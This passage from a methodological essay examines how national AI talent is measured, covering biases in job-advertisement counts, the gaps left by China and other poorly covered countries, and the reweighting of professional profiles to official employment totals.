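A skill has different names in different languages. German employers abbreviate artificial intelligence as "KI", and French and Spanish employers write "IA". Software that reads one language better than another will find more of the AI jobs in countries that use the language it reads better.

In November 2025, Lightcast introduced a new model for tagging skills in advertisements written in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, and warned users to expect shifts in the results. In January 2026 it added advertisements from several national sources, which raised its 2025 totals by an estimated 30% in the Netherlands, 20% in Germany and Spain, and 3% in the United Kingdom. The 2026 AI Index warns that historical counts may differ from those in earlier versions and links to Lightcast's note about these changes.

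The table in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) compares that edition's newest figure with the previous edition's.

| Country | 2024 share, 2025 edition | 2025 share, 2026 edition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.27% | 4.69% | 1.43 |
| United States | 1.79% | 2.56% | 1.43 |
| United Kingdom | 1.26% | 1.93% | 1.53 |
| Australia | 1.14% | 1.78% | 1.56 |
| Chile | 0.65% | 2.41% | 3.71 |
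| Spain | 1.24% | 3.31% | 2.67 |
| Mexico | 0.73% | 1.38% | 1.89 |
| Italy | 0.87% | 1.33% | 1.53 |
| Germany | 1.15% | 1.13% | 0.98 |
| France | 1.10% | 0.99% | 0.90 |
| Netherlands | 1.25% | 1.04% | 0.83 |
| Austria | 1.06% | 0.84% | 0.79 |

The AI share of job advertisements grew at nearly the same rate in the four countries where employers mainly advertise in English. It grew faster in the Spanish-speaking countries and fell in the German-speaking countries, France and the Netherlands. A change in how well the software reads each language is a more natural explanation than a real change in demand, because it would be surprising for AI hiring to follow language so closely. The added advertisements may also have lowered some shares. If the extra 30% in the Netherlands had included no AI jobs, a share of 1.25% would have fallen to 0.96%.

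An analyst who wants a growth rate should therefore take both years from the same edition. Even then, the two years may not be equally complete. Lightcast's *Changes to Volumes in the Global Postings within Talent Analyst* lists an earlier revision, from February 2025, that raised Croatia's total by 50% for 2020 but only 10% for 2024. If the old data had shown Croatian advertisements doubling between those years, the revised data would show growth of only 47%.

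Lightcast plans to extend the new tagging model to more languages, so the figures for countries such as Poland, Sweden and Croatia may shift. A native speaker could test a country's figure by reading a few hundred software and data advertisements that the model left untagged. If many of them are for AI jobs, the published share is too low.

### When every employer mentions AI

Keyword inflation occurs when advertisements for jobs that do not involve building AI begin to mention it. Counting every advertisement that lists one AI skill as an AI job makes an estimate very vulnerable to this, and there are signs that it already affects the American figure.

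In June 2026, CSET built a stricter measure from the same supplier's data. Its researchers labelled 1,023 advertisements by hand, wrote more than 60 rules to label another 50,000, and used the results to train a classifier that reads each advertisement's title and full text, including the duties. The classifier found 331,445 US advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, or 0.8% of the total. The AI Index count for the same year is about 995,000, judging by its figures for California. Only about a third of the US AI jobs in the AI Index would then involve developing AI.

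CSET's count has errors too. In a test on 108 advertisements, the classifier wrongly labelled about one in nine of those that were not for AI development jobs as AI development jobs. This error rate must be far lower across all advertisements, since the classifier gave only 0.8% of them that label. As with interface's classifier, a small test therefore gives little idea of how many of the 331,445 were counted wrongly.

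The AI Index's own data on skills support the same conclusion. Python, the usual programming language for building AI models, appeared in 258,674 of the American AI advertisements, or about 26%. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of all US advertisements with a skill in the general "artificial intelligence" group rose from 0.94% to 1.70%. That is almost as large as the rise in the overall American AI share, from 1.79% to 2.56%, while the machine learning share rose only from 0.92% to 0.99%. An advertisement can belong to both groups, and the editions may not be fully comparable.

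Indeed Hiring Lab searched several hundred thousand US job advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords, and grouped the mentions by the words around them to see what employers mean when they mention AI. About 52% of the advertisements concerned building AI or using it directly, 14% described AI tools that the employer used for recruiting, and a quarter had no clear context. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruiting tools. Even the 52% includes marketing and management jobs whose holders would mostly use AI products.

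The choice of keywords also changes the measured share of AI jobs. In August 2025, one in six Indeed advertisements in Singapore mentioned AI, according to HRD's *Singapore posts highest share of job ads mentioning AI*. That is more than three times Lightcast's share for the year. Indeed's keyword list includes "data science", although CSET classed only 52% of data scientist advertisements as AI development jobs.

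Canada is the clearest case of an inflated count. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in their advertisements whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the share of Ontario advertisements on Indeed that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. Mentions increased in all 48 occupations it tracks, with large jumps in pharmacy, retail and home care. The share in the rest of Canada rose from 4% to 12%, partly because national retailers used the same wording in every province. The average for nine other advanced economies was 7% in May and rising slowly.

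If Ontario had 40% of Canada's advertisements, the national share would have risen from 6% to about 18% in seven months, mainly because of a law about hiring software. Lightcast looks for skills in context, so its data may be less affected. The 2026 figures, which Our World in Data expects in April 2027, will test this. A jump in that year would be poor evidence of demand for AI workers until someone has read a sample of the Canadian advertisements.

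### From advertisements to workers

Even a perfect count of AI advertisements would not give the size of the AI workforce. Suppose one country has 100,000 AI workers and 30% of them change jobs each year, while another has 200,000 and 15% change jobs. If employers advertise every vacancy, both countries will have 30,000 advertisements a year.

The result also depends on whether the analyst counts new advertisements or those still online. Lightcast offers both. If AI jobs are 1% of new advertisements but stay online for 60 days, while others come down after 30, they make up about 2% of the advertisements online at any time. Vacancy surveys usually count the vacancies open at one time, so comparing them with new advertisements requires an estimate of how long vacancies stay open.

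Napierala and colleagues mention that some employers keep advertisements online for jobs they are not trying to fill, but do not estimate how common this is. This practice distorts the AI share only if it is more or less common for AI jobs than for others. In the example with a published share of 1.9%, if 30% of AI advertisements and 15% of the rest were for jobs employers were not trying to fill, the AI share among genuine advertisements would be 1.57%.

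The number of advertisements can also rise without more hiring. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the number of advertisements per hire rose by 264% in the year to July 2026. At that rate, a group of employers that tripled its advertisements would have hired 18% fewer people. Employers may be reposting jobs more often, advertising without intending to hire, or struggling to choose among applicants, but the increase alone is not enough to identify the cause.

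CSET nonetheless estimates the AI development workforce from advertisements. For each occupation, it multiplies the share of advertisements that are for AI development by the number of people employed, and then adds up the results. This gives about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States in March 2026, or 0.3% of employment. Starting from employment totals keeps the heavy advertising of software jobs from inflating the estimate, as it would if CSET applied the 0.8% share of advertisements to the whole workforce.

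The method can still overcount AI workers within an occupation if AI jobs turn over or grow faster than the others. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, 10,000 of whom develop AI, employers might advertise 30 posts a year for every 100 AI workers and 15 for every 100 others. AI jobs would then account for 3,000 of the 16,500 advertisements, and the method would estimate 18,200 AI workers, 82% too many. CSET acknowledges that nobody has directly tested its assumption for AI jobs. An analyst with profile histories could test it by comparing how often AI workers and their colleagues in the same occupation changed employers during the year.

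## Estimating countries the platforms barely cover

The checks on profiles, code and job advertisements work only if a source covers enough of a country for an analyst to work out what it misses. Most Western platforms don't cover enough of China, which may have the largest AI workforce in the world. Analysts therefore have to estimate China's AI talent from other evidence, and each kind gives a different estimate.

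### LinkedIn's withdrawal from China

LinkedIn launched a localised Chinese version in February 2014. It stopped accepting new members there in March 2021 to review its compliance with Chinese law, according to TMTPost. That October it announced that it would close the site, which had 54 million users. LinkedIn cited "a significantly more challenging operating environment and greater compliance requirements" (McGregor, 2021). The replacement was a job-search app with no social feed (Fortune, 2021), which LinkedIn released as InCareer. InCareer closed on 9 August 2023. LinkedIn blamed fierce competition and the state of the economy (Fortune, 2023), and said it would delete all InCareer accounts and their data, according to SHINE.

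InCareer had about 960,000 monthly users in March 2023, far fewer than the recruitment sites 51job (18.5 million) and Boss Zhipin (17.3 million), according to figures in TechNode (2023). A third site, Zhaopin, had 320 million total users, compared with InCareer's 57 million, according to The Daily Upside's *LinkedIn is the Latest Setback for Western Companies in China*. The app Maimai is the nearest Chinese equivalent to LinkedIn as a network. Employers, but not the public, can normally see the CVs on a recruitment site, so companies that compile public profiles, such as Revelio, cannot collect them.

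LinkedIn's coverage of China was poor even before it left. China has more than 700 million workers, so 54 million members would be about 7% of them. Meeting LinkedIn's 40% rule would have taken nearly 300 million members. At 7% coverage, a published AI concentration could have been up to 14 times the true one.

People in China who still have profiles on Western sites are probably much more likely than their colleagues to work for foreign companies, to have studied abroad or to want a job overseas. Multiplying their number by 14 or 20 would produce a large estimate that describes this group rather than the country's AI workforce as a whole.

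### How two major reports handle the gap

Pal and colleagues call China's absence from interface's country comparison a data limitation rather than a finding. They cite independent estimates that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have tech talent pools of more than 500,000 people. Those pools include all kinds of technology workers, so the estimates can't replace the missing AI count.

The same publication gives India "over 16% of the global AI workforce". If the calculation left out China, that percentage is too high. For example, if China had a fifth of the world's AI workers, every other country's share would be a fifth smaller than published, and India's 16% would become 12.8%.

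The other problem is that the 16% may include people of Indian origin who work abroad, such as an engineer from Chennai working in California. Pal and colleagues link the figure to a Fortune India story about a study by the investment company Prosus and the consultancy BCG, and the story's web address refers to "Indian-origin professionals". Interface's data also suggest that the figure does not describe people working in India. Bengaluru alone has more than 207,000 of interface's 1.6 million AI workers, or 13%, and India's total is only slightly below the American one. Analysts would need to check the Prosus and BCG study before quoting the 16% as India's share of the workforce.

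The AI Index relies on Zeki's figures, which exclude China, for its claim that the United States leads in AI talent. It discloses the exclusion in its section on authors and inventors, but not in the chapter highlight that most readers will see.

According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 index, Zeki has identified 658,000 people. It uses information that people or companies have published online, buys some data from vendors, and avoids anything behind a login. After the United States, India and Germany, the countries with the largest counts are the United Kingdom (34,370), Canada (31,450) and France (18,820).

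The index charts 21 countries with a combined count of about 523,500 people. The other 134,500 people, a fifth of the total, either live in countries the index does not show or have no known country, so the lower ranks are uncertain. South Korea is sixteenth of the 21 with 5,960 people, but those 134,500 people would be enough for 22 more countries with slightly larger counts. Its world rank could be anywhere from sixteenth to thirty-eighth, without accounting for China.

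Zeki's totals have also grown too fast to be counts of the same population. Its 2024 report covered 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers, according to HRTech Cube. Its 2025 report covered around 800,000 people in 115 countries, again excluding China, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. Zeki must have widened its definition, its sources or both, because the number of top AI specialists did not grow by 660,000 in a year.

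A rule in the appendix could also inflate the American count. When a career history has no end date for the latest job, Zeki assumes the person is still in their last known country. This keeps people in the data when they are slow to update a profile. But a researcher who leaves Seattle for Shenzhen and stops updating their profile may be counted in the United States indefinitely, and the migration figures may never include the move. Moves to countries that Zeki covers are easier to detect, because the new jobs are more likely to appear in its sources.

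### Counting conference authors

The best-known substitute for platform data is a count of the people who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. It works as well for China as for the United States because every accepted paper lists its authors and their institutions.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes how MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, built the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted in 2019 and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal or university websites. It recorded where each author took their first degree, as a rough proxy for origin, and where they went to graduate school and worked.

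| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% |

The 47% comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and the other figures from Sheehan and Zhuang. In 2019, 56% of the authors with a first degree from China were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Measuring national talent by education would have put China first that year, while measuring it by place of work would have put it far behind the United States.

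The sample is small, and its 675 authors provide fewer than 675 independent observations because co-authors often work in the same place. The margin of error on the 29% is 3.4 percentage points if every author is independent, and 6.7 points if only the 175 papers are independent. The rise to 47% is far larger than either margin.

The Economist repeated the exercise with 600 papers from 2025. Half of their almost 4,000 authors had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The article also reports an estimate by the research-data company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* repeats that claim. A reader could thus find the AI Index putting the United States first and The Economist putting China far ahead, but the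 two do not contradict each other as measurements, because Zeki never counted China.

Anyone looking for a newer edition of the tracker may find an unsigned web page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0", but its figures are unreliable. According to the page, 4,622 people wrote the papers accepted at three conferences, but those conferences accepted 9,087 papers. That would be about one author for every two papers, whereas MacroPolo found nearly four authors per paper. The page also puts the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019 at 16%, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 37%. It gives 38% as the share of top researchers who trained in China, but the same site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47%.

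Conference data can also test claims about people returning to China, which profile data cannot do well. In 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were then at US institutions. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The margin of error is about 7 points, so retention was high even at the low end of the range, about 80%.

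In Interface's profile data, however, the share of AI workers in the United States with a Chinese first degree fell from 10.6% in April 2024 to 7.7% in September 2025. Pal and colleagues found similar declines in every major destination and link them to Chinese researchers returning home. But their data barely cover China, so they can see people disappear from the American profiles but can't see them arrive in China. The share would also fall if other groups grew. If no Chinese-trained worker had left, the total American AI workforce would have needed to grow by 38% to produce the same drop. That is a lot for 17 months, so a combination of departures, growth in other groups and lost profiles seems more likely than any one alone.

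Sheehan and Zhuang's findings may not apply to the whole workforce. They followed established researchers, who may have had tenure or a well-paid job to keep them, and their sample could not include anyone who arrived after 2019. They also classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing could live in China but count as being at a US institution. An estimate of the people available to a national economy should count them where they live.

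### Why elite rankings and workforce rankings differ

Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 listed roughly 5,500 authors, counting people once for each paper they wrote. The AI workforce that Interface counts, which excludes China, is about 300 times as large. A country ranking based on NeurIPS authors applies to that workforce only if AI workers in each country are equally likely to write a NeurIPS paper.

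Suppose one country has 100,000 AI workers and 2% of them publish at top conferences, while another has 300,000 and 0.5% publish. The first has 2,000 elite authors and the second has 1,500, even though the first has only a third as many workers. Publication rates depend on how many workers have doctorates, whether their employers allow publication and whether they write in English, as well as on ability.

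In 2022, US institutions had 1.5 times as many NeurIPS authors as Chinese ones. China would have had the larger AI workforce that year if its AI workers were less than two-thirds as likely as American ones to write a NeurIPS paper. A gap that large is quite plausible for a country with many engineers who apply existing models in industry, but the conference data cannot confirm it.

Even within research, the result depends on how selective the measure is. For NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers produced about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the wider upper tier. An analyst trying to predict breakthroughs might prefer the first figure, while one estimating how many companies could hire a competent machine learning researcher would need a much broader measure than either.

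### Papers and patents

Publication databases are larger than any conference sample. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of AI publications in computer science to China in 2024, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each. The database had no country for 39.3% of publications, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects a change in the records. The United States could overtake China only if its share of those papers were more than 27 percentage points higher than China's. The missing records are therefore unlikely to reverse China's lead, but they could explain the reported three-point fall in the American share.

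A country's number of papers is a poor guide to its number of researchers. Ten people who publish three papers each produce more papers than twenty who publish one each. Raising the quality threshold also narrows the gap between the United States and China. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

Paper counts also leave out many of the people who build commercial systems. Companies contributed 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and six in 2024, even though they produce more than 90% of notable models. A country whose best researchers work at secretive companies would fall in these counts even if it kept all its talent.

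China's lead is even larger in patents. In 2024 it had 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide, compared with 12.1% for the United States. The AI Index assigns each patent to the office that first granted it, so a Korean company's patent counts as American if the US office grants it first. The United States leads in citations, with 52% of those to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, compared with 30% for China. These figures measure where companies seek legal protection and whose patents later ones cite, so they are weak evidence of how many AI workers live in a country.

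### Chinese code sites and recruitment sites

A count based only on GitHub undercounts developers in China, because it misses those who publish only on the Chinese site Gitee. OSS Compass, an open-source measurement service whose founders include Gitee's parent company, analyses projects on both sites. It puts the number of active open-source developers at 2.2 million in China and 1.7 million in the United States.

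Wachs and colleagues found the opposite when they counted GitHub developers for 2019 and 2020, locating more than four in the United States for every one in China. Possible reasons for the discrepancy include the addition of Gitee, growth since 2020, and differences in how the counts define an active developer and assign people to countries.

Double counting is the first thing to check in the OSS Compass figure. Many Chinese developers probably use both sites, and some keep copies of the same project on each. If 500,000 of the 2.2 million Chinese developers were duplicates, China's lead would disappear. Matching accounts by email address would catch only the people who registered with the same address on both sites. The count also covers all open-source software, so even a perfect total would not show how many of these developers work on AI.

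Chinese recruitment sites come closer to representing the workforce, because they hold CVs and advertisements from ordinary companies as well as research laboratories. But outsiders see only the statistics that the site owners choose to publish. User totals are also hard to interpret. Zhaopin's 320 million registered users would be more than 40% of Chinese workers, but a user may have found a job years ago and never returned. Adding the users of several sites would count many people more than once, since job seekers have good reason to register with all of them.

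Advertisements on these sites could measure changes in demand within China, as long as the analyst uses a Chinese keyword list. Many Chinese employers advertise for an "algorithm engineer" (*suanfa gongchengshi*) to build machine learning models. A list translated from English could miss that title, or count every algorithm engineer, including some who do no AI work. Comparisons with Lightcast's figures for other countries would still be unreliable, because the sites, duplicates and counting rules would all differ.

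### China compared with the United States

The table divides China's figure by the American one for six of these indicators. A value above 1 means that China leads.

| Indicator | Unit | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub developers, 2019–20 (Wachs and colleagues) | Accounts with a known country | 0.24 |
| NeurIPS authors, 2022 (Sheehan and Zhuang) | People, by workplace | 0.67 |
| Most-cited AI papers, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | Papers | 0.89 |
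| Open-source developers (OSS Compass) | Active developers | 1.3 |
| AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | Papers | 2.4 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | Patents | 6.2 |

Zeki counts 220,520 American authors and inventors. Multiplying that count by the China-to-US ratio for each indicator gives China from 52,000 to 1.4 million. The range is so wide that it is useless as an estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of indicator.

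The middle rows deserve the most weight for a count like Zeki's because they measure similar research output. They put China somewhere near the United States, and the Chinese share of NeurIPS authors was rising quickly in 2022. The AI Index's claim that the United States is first could still be right, but these data don't strongly support it.

### Other poorly covered countries

Russia blocked LinkedIn in November 2016, after a Moscow court ruled that the company had broken a law requiring Russians' personal data to be stored in Russia. Russian professionals mostly look for work on domestic sites such as HeadHunter. Yet interface's analysis of 84 countries includes Russia and Iran but not China. Because of the block, a Russian profile is more likely to belong to someone who works for a foreign company, uses the site through a connection abroad or has emigrated without updating their location.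 Interface's data for Russia may be no more representative than its data for China.

Interface's minimum of 1,000 AI workers per country protects against small samples but not poor coverage. A country where 2,000 of 100,000 AI workers have profiles would meet the minimum with 2% coverage, while a country with 900 AI workers, all with profiles, would not.

German-speaking countries have a milder version of the problem. Xing has long competed with LinkedIn there, and some professionals use only Xing. Since Xing operates mainly in German, a LinkedIn count probably overrepresents engineers at international companies relative to those at smaller German ones. Combining data from the two networks would improve coverage if analysts can identify people who use both.

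Privacy choices also reduce coverage. Zeki collects only what people have made public, so it misses career details that LinkedIn members show only to logged-in users. If Germans restrict their profiles more often than Indians do, India's 4% lead over Germany in Zeki's data could come from privacy settings alone. Strict data protection rules could also lead vendors to collect less data in some countries, whatever individuals prefer.

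### Reporting an unknown

A country that a source does not cover should appear in the results as unknown. Leaving it out without notice lets readers assume that it ranks below the countries listed. Entering a zero is worse, because the zero will then pull down averages and feed into any index that combines several measures. The Zeki figures could appear like this:

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Note |
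|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | First of the 21 countries shown |
| India | 50,460 | Second of the 21 countries shown |
| Germany | 48,520 | Third of the 21 countries shown |
| China | Unknown | Excluded from Zeki's data; other indicators range from 0.24 to 6.2 times the US level |
| Russia | Unknown | Not among the 21 countries shown |

The United States accounts for 42% of the total across the 21 countries and 34% of all 658,000 people. The label should read "share of identified talent outside China", because neither figure is a share of the world's AI talent.

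The analyst should choose the minimum coverage before looking at the results and apply it to every country. If a country falls below the minimum but is too important to leave out, as LinkedIn judged India to be, its figure should appear unranked in a separate part of the table, beside its estimated coverage.

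## Correcting an estimate by reweighting to official totals

If a platform covers a reasonable share of a country's workers and the statistical office publishes employment by occupation, an analyst can remove part of the selection bias by reweighting the profiles. A profile counts as several workers if few people in its occupation are on the platform, and as little more than one if most are, so the weighted profiles match the country's official mix of occupations. The resulting number of AI workers is right only if AI workers are as likely as others in their occupation to have a profile, and an analyst can't check that with the official figures.

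### Choosing the groups

Reweighting by group helps only if the groups differ both in the share of members who have profiles and in the share who work on AI. Occupations usually differ in both ways. But suppose workers under 35 are twice as likely as older ones to be on the platform, and 2% of each age group works on AI. Weighting by age would leave the estimate at 2%. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica draw the same conclusion from advice in the survey literature against adding variables that predict who is missing but not the quantity of interest.

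Field of study may matter too. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compares graduates in Revelio's profile data with the National Survey of College Graduates, an official US survey, and weights the profiles by field and graduation year. The profiles typically included too many business and communications graduates and too few engineering and education graduates. Engineering graduates are more likely than business graduates to build AI, so the unweighted share of graduates who build AI would probably be too low, even though professional networks overrepresent technical jobs.

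### Finding the totals

Official totals contain errors, and an estimate weighted to them will contain those errors too. *The gig economy in Poland* (2021) describes the weighting in Poland's labour force survey. Each sampled household starts with a weight equal to the reciprocal of its chance of selection. Statisticians then adjust for refusals, using response rates for six sizes of town or village in each province. Finally, they scale the results to match population counts in 48 categories per province, which combine sex, 12 age groups, and urban or rural residence. The categories don't include occupation, so the weighting doesn't correct the survey if too few software developers answer it.

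Official sources can also disagree. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compares the number of employees in each country's household survey with the number of occupied posts in its business survey. In most countries the two figures are within 15% of each other, but in Greece, Hungary and Romania the household figure is more than 20% higher. This is partly because Hungary's business survey leaves out firms with fewer than five employees, so the staff of a four-person startup count toward the household total but not the business total. The analyst should use the total whose definition is closest to the target population.

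### Computing the weights

Post-stratification is the simplest method. It gives every profile in a group the same weight:

weight = workers in the group, from official statistics ÷ profiles in the group

estimated AI workers = sum over all groups of (weight × AI profiles)

The table applies these formulas to an invented country.

| Group | Workers | Profiles | Weight | AI profiles | Estimated AI workers |
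|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software occupations | 400,000 | 320,000 | 1.25 | 16,000 (5%) | 20,000 |
| Researchers | 100,000 | 30,000 | 3.33 | 3,000 (10%) | 10,000 |
| Other professionals | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5,000 (0.5%) | 10,000 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | 1,350,000 | | 24,000 | 40,000 |

The raw count is 24,000 and the weighted estimate is 40,000. Dividing the raw count by the platform's overall coverage of 54% would give a higher figure, 44,400, because it scales up every occupation by the same factor, even though 80% of software workers already have profiles.

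In the estimate of 40,000, only the three AI percentages come from the platform, while the group sizes are official. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which studies the occupations that appear in AI platforms' conversation data, shows the limit of reweighting. When a measure consists only of each occupation's share of platform use, reweighting it to the workforce just gives the occupation's share of employment. Reweighting is therefore worthwhile only for details that official statistics lack, such as who builds AI. It can still change a ranking a great deal. For a measure that also included the content of each occupation's tasks, the raw and reweighted scores had a correlation of 0.78, but reweighting moved customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top and lowered statistical assistants by 340 places.

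The analyst also has to assign every profile to an official occupation, and mistakes in doing so change the weights. If 1,000 of the AI profiles in software belong to self-described "research engineers" and the analyst classifies them as researchers instead, the estimate rises to about 41,700, even though the platform's membership has not changed.

Post-stratification requires the official number of workers in every combination of the grouping variables. Statistical offices often publish employment by occupation and by region, but not the number of software workers in each region. Raking needs only the separate totals for occupation and region. The next table gives invented figures for a smaller country.

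| | Profiles in the capital | Profiles elsewhere | Official number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Other occupations | 30,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Official number of workers | 120,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |

In each round, the analyst multiplies the weights in every row by

official row total ÷ current weighted row total

and then does the same for the columns. Here the analyst first multiplies the software profiles by 1.67 and the others by 2.22 to match the occupation totals. That puts 133,300 workers in the capital, which is too many, so the analyst multiplies the capital's figures by 0.9 and the rest by 1.08. Software now has 96,000 workers instead of 100,000, and a new round begins. After a few rounds all four totals fit, with about 62,000 software workers in the capital.

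Raking preserves the association between the two variables. In the profiles, the odds of living in the capital are four times as high for software workers as for others, and raking doesn't change that ratio. If the platform is popular mainly with software workers in the capital, the estimate of 62,000 is too high, and the error can't be detected from the official totals.

Calibration weighting, which Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set out in 1992, includes both methods as special cases. *Enhancing the Demand for Labour survey by including skills* (2019) applies it to Polish job advertisements. Each record i starts with a weight dᵢ, and the analyst looks for new weights wᵢ that stay as close as possible to the old ones while reproducing the official totals T:

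minimise Σ g(wᵢ, dᵢ) subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = T

Here xᵢ contains the known characteristics of record i, and g measures the distance between the old and new weights. The characteristics can include numbers, such as years of experience, as well as group membership. Profiles have no sampling design, so their starting weight can be the total workforce divided by the number of profiles. T is often a survey estimate, as in the version of the constraint in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling* (2020), and the margin of error should then include that survey's sampling error.

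### Trimming and checking

A group with few profiles gets a large weight, and a handful of people can then decide the result. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 profiles, of which 100 have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1. An approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the factor by which unequal weights multiply the variance of an average:

n × Σwᵢ² ÷ (Σwᵢ)²

The factor is about 25 here. Trimming the weights, in this case by capping them at 10, lowers it to 1.7. But the 100 profiles then represent 1,000 workers instead of 10,000, so trimming reduces noise but introduces some bias. In the three-group example the factor is only 1.04, so there is no reason to trim. After trimming, the analyst rescales the weights to the official total, recomputes the number of AI workers and publishes the result with and without the cap.

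An estimate for a later year needs new weights. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) compares US job advertisements with official employment and finds that the mismatch changes noticeably from year to year for several occupations. If coverage rises and the analyst keeps the old weights, the weighted estimate will show the same false growth as a raw count.

Weighted data reproduce the totals used to build the weights, unless the analyst has trimmed the weights, so agreement with those totals is no evidence that the estimate is right. A check needs a figure that was not used in the weights. If the weights use occupation, the analyst could compare the weighted number of workers in each region with official regional employment. A figure more directly related to AI would be better. For example, where universities publish staff lists, the analyst could count their machine learning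 researchers and compare the total with the weighted estimate for the same universities.

### When weighting fails

Post-stratification assumes that data are missing at random within each group. For AI talent, this means an AI worker is as likely to have a profile as the average worker in the same group. The table shows three possible versions of the software group in the example.

| True AI workers in software | Share with a profile | AI profiles | Weighted estimate |
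|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 100% | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 25,000 | 64% | 16,000 | 20,000 |

The weighted estimate of 40,000 AI workers is correct if AI workers in every group are as likely as the group's average member to have a profile. If they are 1.25 times as likely, the country has 32,000, and if they are 0.8 times as likely, it has 50,000. Weighting can't show which case is true, because the analyst would have the same 320,000 profiles, 16,000 AI labels and official total of 400,000 in all three. In terms of Meng's formula, weighting removes the error from differences between groups but leaves the error from the correlation between platform use and AI work within each group.

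Both ratios are plausible. Recruiters pursue AI engineers on professional networks, which would raise the ratio, but engineers at secretive laboratories may keep no public profile, which would lower it. Two countries with weighted estimates of 40,000 could therefore have 32,000 and 50,000 AI workers, a gap of 56%. The only firm limit is the raw count. If every label is correct and nobody has two profiles, the country has at least 24,000 AI workers.

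Official groups are often too broad for accurate reweighting. If the statistical office combined software workers and researchers, the estimate in the example would fall from 40,000 to 37,100. Researchers are more likely to work on AI, but they would get the same weight as software workers, whom the platform covers better. Combining all three groups would raise the estimate to 44,400. Merging groups can therefore move the estimate in either direction, and an analyst who has only the merged totals can't tell which.

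A group with no profiles can't be weighted, because the formula would divide by zero. If no researchers had profiles, leaving them out would give an estimate of 30,000 AI workers. Merging them with other professionals would give 30,500, because the calculation would assume that 0.5% of researchers work on AI when the true share is 10%. A more complex method, multilevel regression and post-stratification, predicts the missing group's share from similar groups and then applies the official totals. It works only if the groups are alike in the ways that affect their share of AI workers.

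### Revelio's sampling weights

Revelio Labs, which supplies interface's profile data, uses a version of post-stratification. According to its *Methodologies*, the company's software assigns each job title and location to official occupation codes, with a probability for each code. It then counts profiles by occupation and country, smooths the counts to allow for coding errors, and compares them with official employment to estimate the chance that a worker has a profile. Each profile's weight is the reciprocal of that chance.

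Weights outside the United States rest on weaker evidence. Revelio uses detailed occupational totals from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the United States, and extrapolates to other countries with data from the International Labour Organization. It assumes that occupation and country affect the chance of having a profile independently, and multiplies the two effects. If American engineers are twice as likely as American nurses to have a profile, the method assumes the same ratio in every country. In a country where few people other than engineers use professional networks, engineers might really be five or six times as likely. If the method then put an engineer's chance at 45% when it was really 60%, its estimates of all engineers and of AI engineers would both be a third too high.

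Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving countries out. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses Revelio's weighted series, but only for firms headquartered in the Americas and Europe, because coverage is thinner elsewhere and has grown as more people joined the platforms. This approach doesn't work for a ranking that includes India or Singapore.

For the United States, Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) adds more layers of weighting to a sample of about 104 million profiles, or 65% of the workforce. It scales the profiles at individual companies to match headcounts in sources such as annual filings. It further weights them to match official employment by occupation and metropolitan area, and then by occupation and sector. The sample leaves out freelancers, the self-employed and companies with fewer than five observed profiles, which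 means many founders and very small AI startups are missing before the weighting begins.

Revelio checks the result against the government's monthly payroll survey, which is separate from the survey behind its occupation weights. The document gives the correlation between monthly changes in total employment as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another. Both are far above the 0.31 correlation between the government's own payroll and household surveys. This is good evidence that Revelio's series follows total US employment, but AI developers are only about 0.3% of that total by CSET's estimate, so their number could be badly wrong without affecting the correlation. The comparison also reflects a separate model that adjusts for people who are slow to update their profiles. Revelio's general documentation doesn't give the error before and after weighting, so a buyer can't tell how much the weights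 help.

### Eurostat's combined vacancy rates

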